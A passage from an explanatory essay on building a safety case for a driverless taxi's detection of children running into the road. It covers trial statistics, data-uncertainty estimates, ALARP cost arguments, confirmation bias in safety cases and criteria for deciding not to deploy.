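| What the 300 trials consist of | Effective number of trials | Highest failure probability | Collisions a year, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 different children | 300 | 1% | 0.5 |
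| 30 children, ten runs each | 30 | 9.5% | 4.8 |
| One child, 300 runs | 1 | 95% | 47.5 |

Repeated real trials provide more information than a single trial but less than the same number of independent trials, because timing and light vary only slightly between runs. In a deterministic simulator, 300 runs with identical settings all produce the same result, so they count as one trial.

Varied trials can also be unrepresentative. Suppose all 300 take place at noon, but one encounter in five happens at dusk and the car fails in 30% of those. The fleet will then have 50 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3 collisions a year, six times the supposed maximum.

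The company may test hard cases more often than they occur, provided it corrects for this afterwards. If dusk makes up 60% of the trials but 20% of real encounters, each failure at dusk should count as one third of a failure. This correction requires knowing how common each condition is among real dart-outs, and the recordings needed to estimate that are missing. Without them, it is safer to apply the limit to each condition separately.

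### Measuring the uncertainty from incomplete data

In *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?* (2023), de Gelder and Op den Camp define risk in the same way as the calculation above:

risk = encounters per hour × probability of a crash in an encounter

Their contribution is to measure the uncertainty of both factors. They used 63 hours of recorded driving and a simple adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. They fitted a smooth probability distribution to the recorded speeds, gaps and decelerations, drew new situations from it and simulated them.

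To find out how much the result depended on the particular recordings, they used bootstrapping. They drew a new sample of the same size from the recorded events, with some events appearing several times and others not at all, and estimated the crash probability again. They did this 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty from limited data, which they compared with the uncertainty from running only 10,000 simulations.

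| Situation | Recorded events | Crash probability | Standard deviation from limited data | Standard deviation from limited simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 1,300 | 0.73% | 0.15 points | 0.013 points |
| Vehicle cuts in | 297 | 0.19% | 0.14 points | 0.009 points |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 291 | 0.92% | 0.51 points | 0.013 points |

Limited data caused at least eleven times as much uncertainty as the limited number of simulations, so running a million more simulations would hardly have helped. After about 37 hours, the car, travelling at 100 km/h, approached a vehicle travelling at 41 km/h, and this event alone produced a visible peak in the estimated risk. Most simulated crashes came from such extremes, where recordings are scarcest.

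The method cannot handle a scenario that is missing altogether. With no recorded dart-outs, it estimates zero encounters per hour and has no events to resample, so it gives a risk of zero. By the rule of three, however, the true rate could still be as high as one every 21 hours after 63 hours without a dart-out. De Gelder and Op den Camp treat missing categories as a separate problem and suggest comparing it to estimating how many species a biologist has not yet seen. That could indicate how many kinds of event are missing, but not which ones or how dangerous they are.

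The company therefore has to take children's speeds and positions from other sources, such as crash reconstructions, and show how the result changes if those sources are wrong.

### Who accepts the risk and what reopens the question

The person who accepts the remaining risk should not be someone who needs the detector ready by a certain date. Hawkins and colleagues write that independence between developers and verifiers should be proportionate to how critical the model is, and may require separate teams or organisations. The National Academies go further and suggest that several teams write the requirements independently. If one team lists children running out between parked cars and another does not, the company learns about the gap before it collects any data.

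After launch, the company can check its assumptions against fleet data. If dart-outs occur once per million kilometres, as assumed, the fleet should record about five in its first 5 million kilometres, which it will cover in roughly five weeks. The chance of recording ten or more would be only 3% at that rate, but ten or more would be almost certain if the true rate were five per million. The threshold in the draft would reveal such an error quickly, as long as the cars record dart-outs that the detector missed.

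One collision is harder to interpret, because even if the failure probability is only 0.2%, there is about a 10% chance of at least one collision in the first 50 encounters. A collision would not disprove the claim, but the company should still reopen the case, because the trials may have left out whatever caused it. Hawkins (2025) notes in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that an operator may have to restrict or halt a system while it assesses such a challenge.

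### When cost is a valid argument

A much shorter rationale might read, "The data contain no children running into the road because such data are too expensive." This may be true, but it leaves out how often children run into the road, how the car responds and what the company has done to protect them.

British safety law has a stricter test for arguments from cost. Employers must reduce many risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces this in workplaces, traces the test to *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An owner may leave out a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

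HSE's guidance does not govern the approval of cars, but Picardi and colleagues use the same phrase to define safety for machine-learned components, and the test works well for data gaps. Justifying a gap as "too expensive" gives the cost but not the risk it must be weighed against.

Suppose the company considers lowering its speed limit beside parked vehicles from 15 to 10 km/h. If the fleet drives 2 million kilometres a year past such vehicles, the lower limit would add about 67,000 hours of driving, which costs £2 million at £30 an hour. If it prevents 0.4 collisions a year, and the company values preventing each at £2 million, the benefit is £0.8 million, so the cost is 2.5 times the benefit.

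HSE has no fixed formula for how far costs must exceed benefits before a measure can be ruled out, but it reports a rule of thumb from nuclear safety that the factor may have to be two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. It also expects a sensitivity analysis. If dart-outs are five times as common as assumed, the benefit rises to £4 million and the company has to adopt the measure.

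HSE also wants companies to consider measures location by location. If streets near schools make up 10% of the distance but half of the dart-outs, slowing down only there costs £0.2 million and brings a benefit of £0.4 million. A company that assesses the measure only for the whole city could wrongly reject it.

Several common excuses fail under these principles. Neither a company's ability to afford a measure nor the financial viability of its project is a legitimate factor. It is no defence that every competitor trains on similar clips, because a practice can be universal in an industry and still not be good enough. Cost-benefit analysis can't be the sole argument. A company could still exaggerate its costs or understate the risk, but it would have to do so in figures that a reviewer can check.

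### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

A more basic objection is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. According to Hawkins, Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* notes that the review also described a "culture of paper safety". Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

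Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is not convinced by the usual reply, which is to have someone independent review the case. In *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion named after a newspaper article, she argues that reviewers suffer from the same bias as authors. She prefers rules that require a specific process, because a company then cannot choose which information to give the regulator. She also doubts that American regulators have the expertise and money to evaluate every argument.

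Leveson is right about the choice of evidence, because the company in the draft above chose the 300 trials itself and could have avoided the hard ones without noticing. But required tests have gaps too. UN Regulation 152, for example, has no test with a hidden pedestrian. It would be better to require a hidden-child test with a dummy the company has not seen, and to use the safety case for everything the test leaves out.

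Hawkins tries to reduce the bias by making developers challenge each claim as they write it. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a video in which the car fails to brake for a running child. An undercutting challenge weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false, such as the fact that all 300 trials used the same dummy. The developers record each challenge and how they dealt with it, so an outside reviewer can look for challenges they missed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) recommend a similar record and point out that some doubts will remain unresolved.

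There is little evidence on how well any of this works. Leveson has written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak, because offshore drilling is dangerous with or without safety cases. But Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, also call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. They accept confirmation bias as a credible objection, although two of them helped to write AMLAS.

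### Collect more data, narrow the domain or do not deploy

The company should collect more data when it can do so safely and the data could change the decision. It can run another 1,200 trials and check another 2.4 million kilometres of video. It can also film children running on a closed street, with no moving car, to improve the detector. The National Academies suggest plotting accuracy against the amount of training data. If the curve is still rising, more examples will probably help.

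Narrowing the domain makes sense when the evidence is good for some conditions and the car can reliably recognise them. The company could begin on streets without roadside parking, but it can't exclude children who run into the road, and they can still come out from a queue of traffic.

Some results should rule out driverless operation. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) describes a procedure in which failing a prescribed test ends the evaluation, and assessors weigh risks only if the system has passed. A sensible test of this kind would fail the car if it hit a child dummy at a speed from which it could have stopped. The company could not make up for such a failure by repeating the run until the car passed. After one failure, it would need about 2,400 trials in total to support a failure probability of 0.2%. If it changed the software, it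 would have to start again with 1,500 new trials.

The company should also not deploy if it has no evidence of how the car responds to a running child, or if the only safe speed is too slow for a taxi service. By HSE's principles, the viability of a project is no reason to accept the risk, even if driving at walking pace would ruin the business. The company could still put a trained driver behind the wheel and keep recording.
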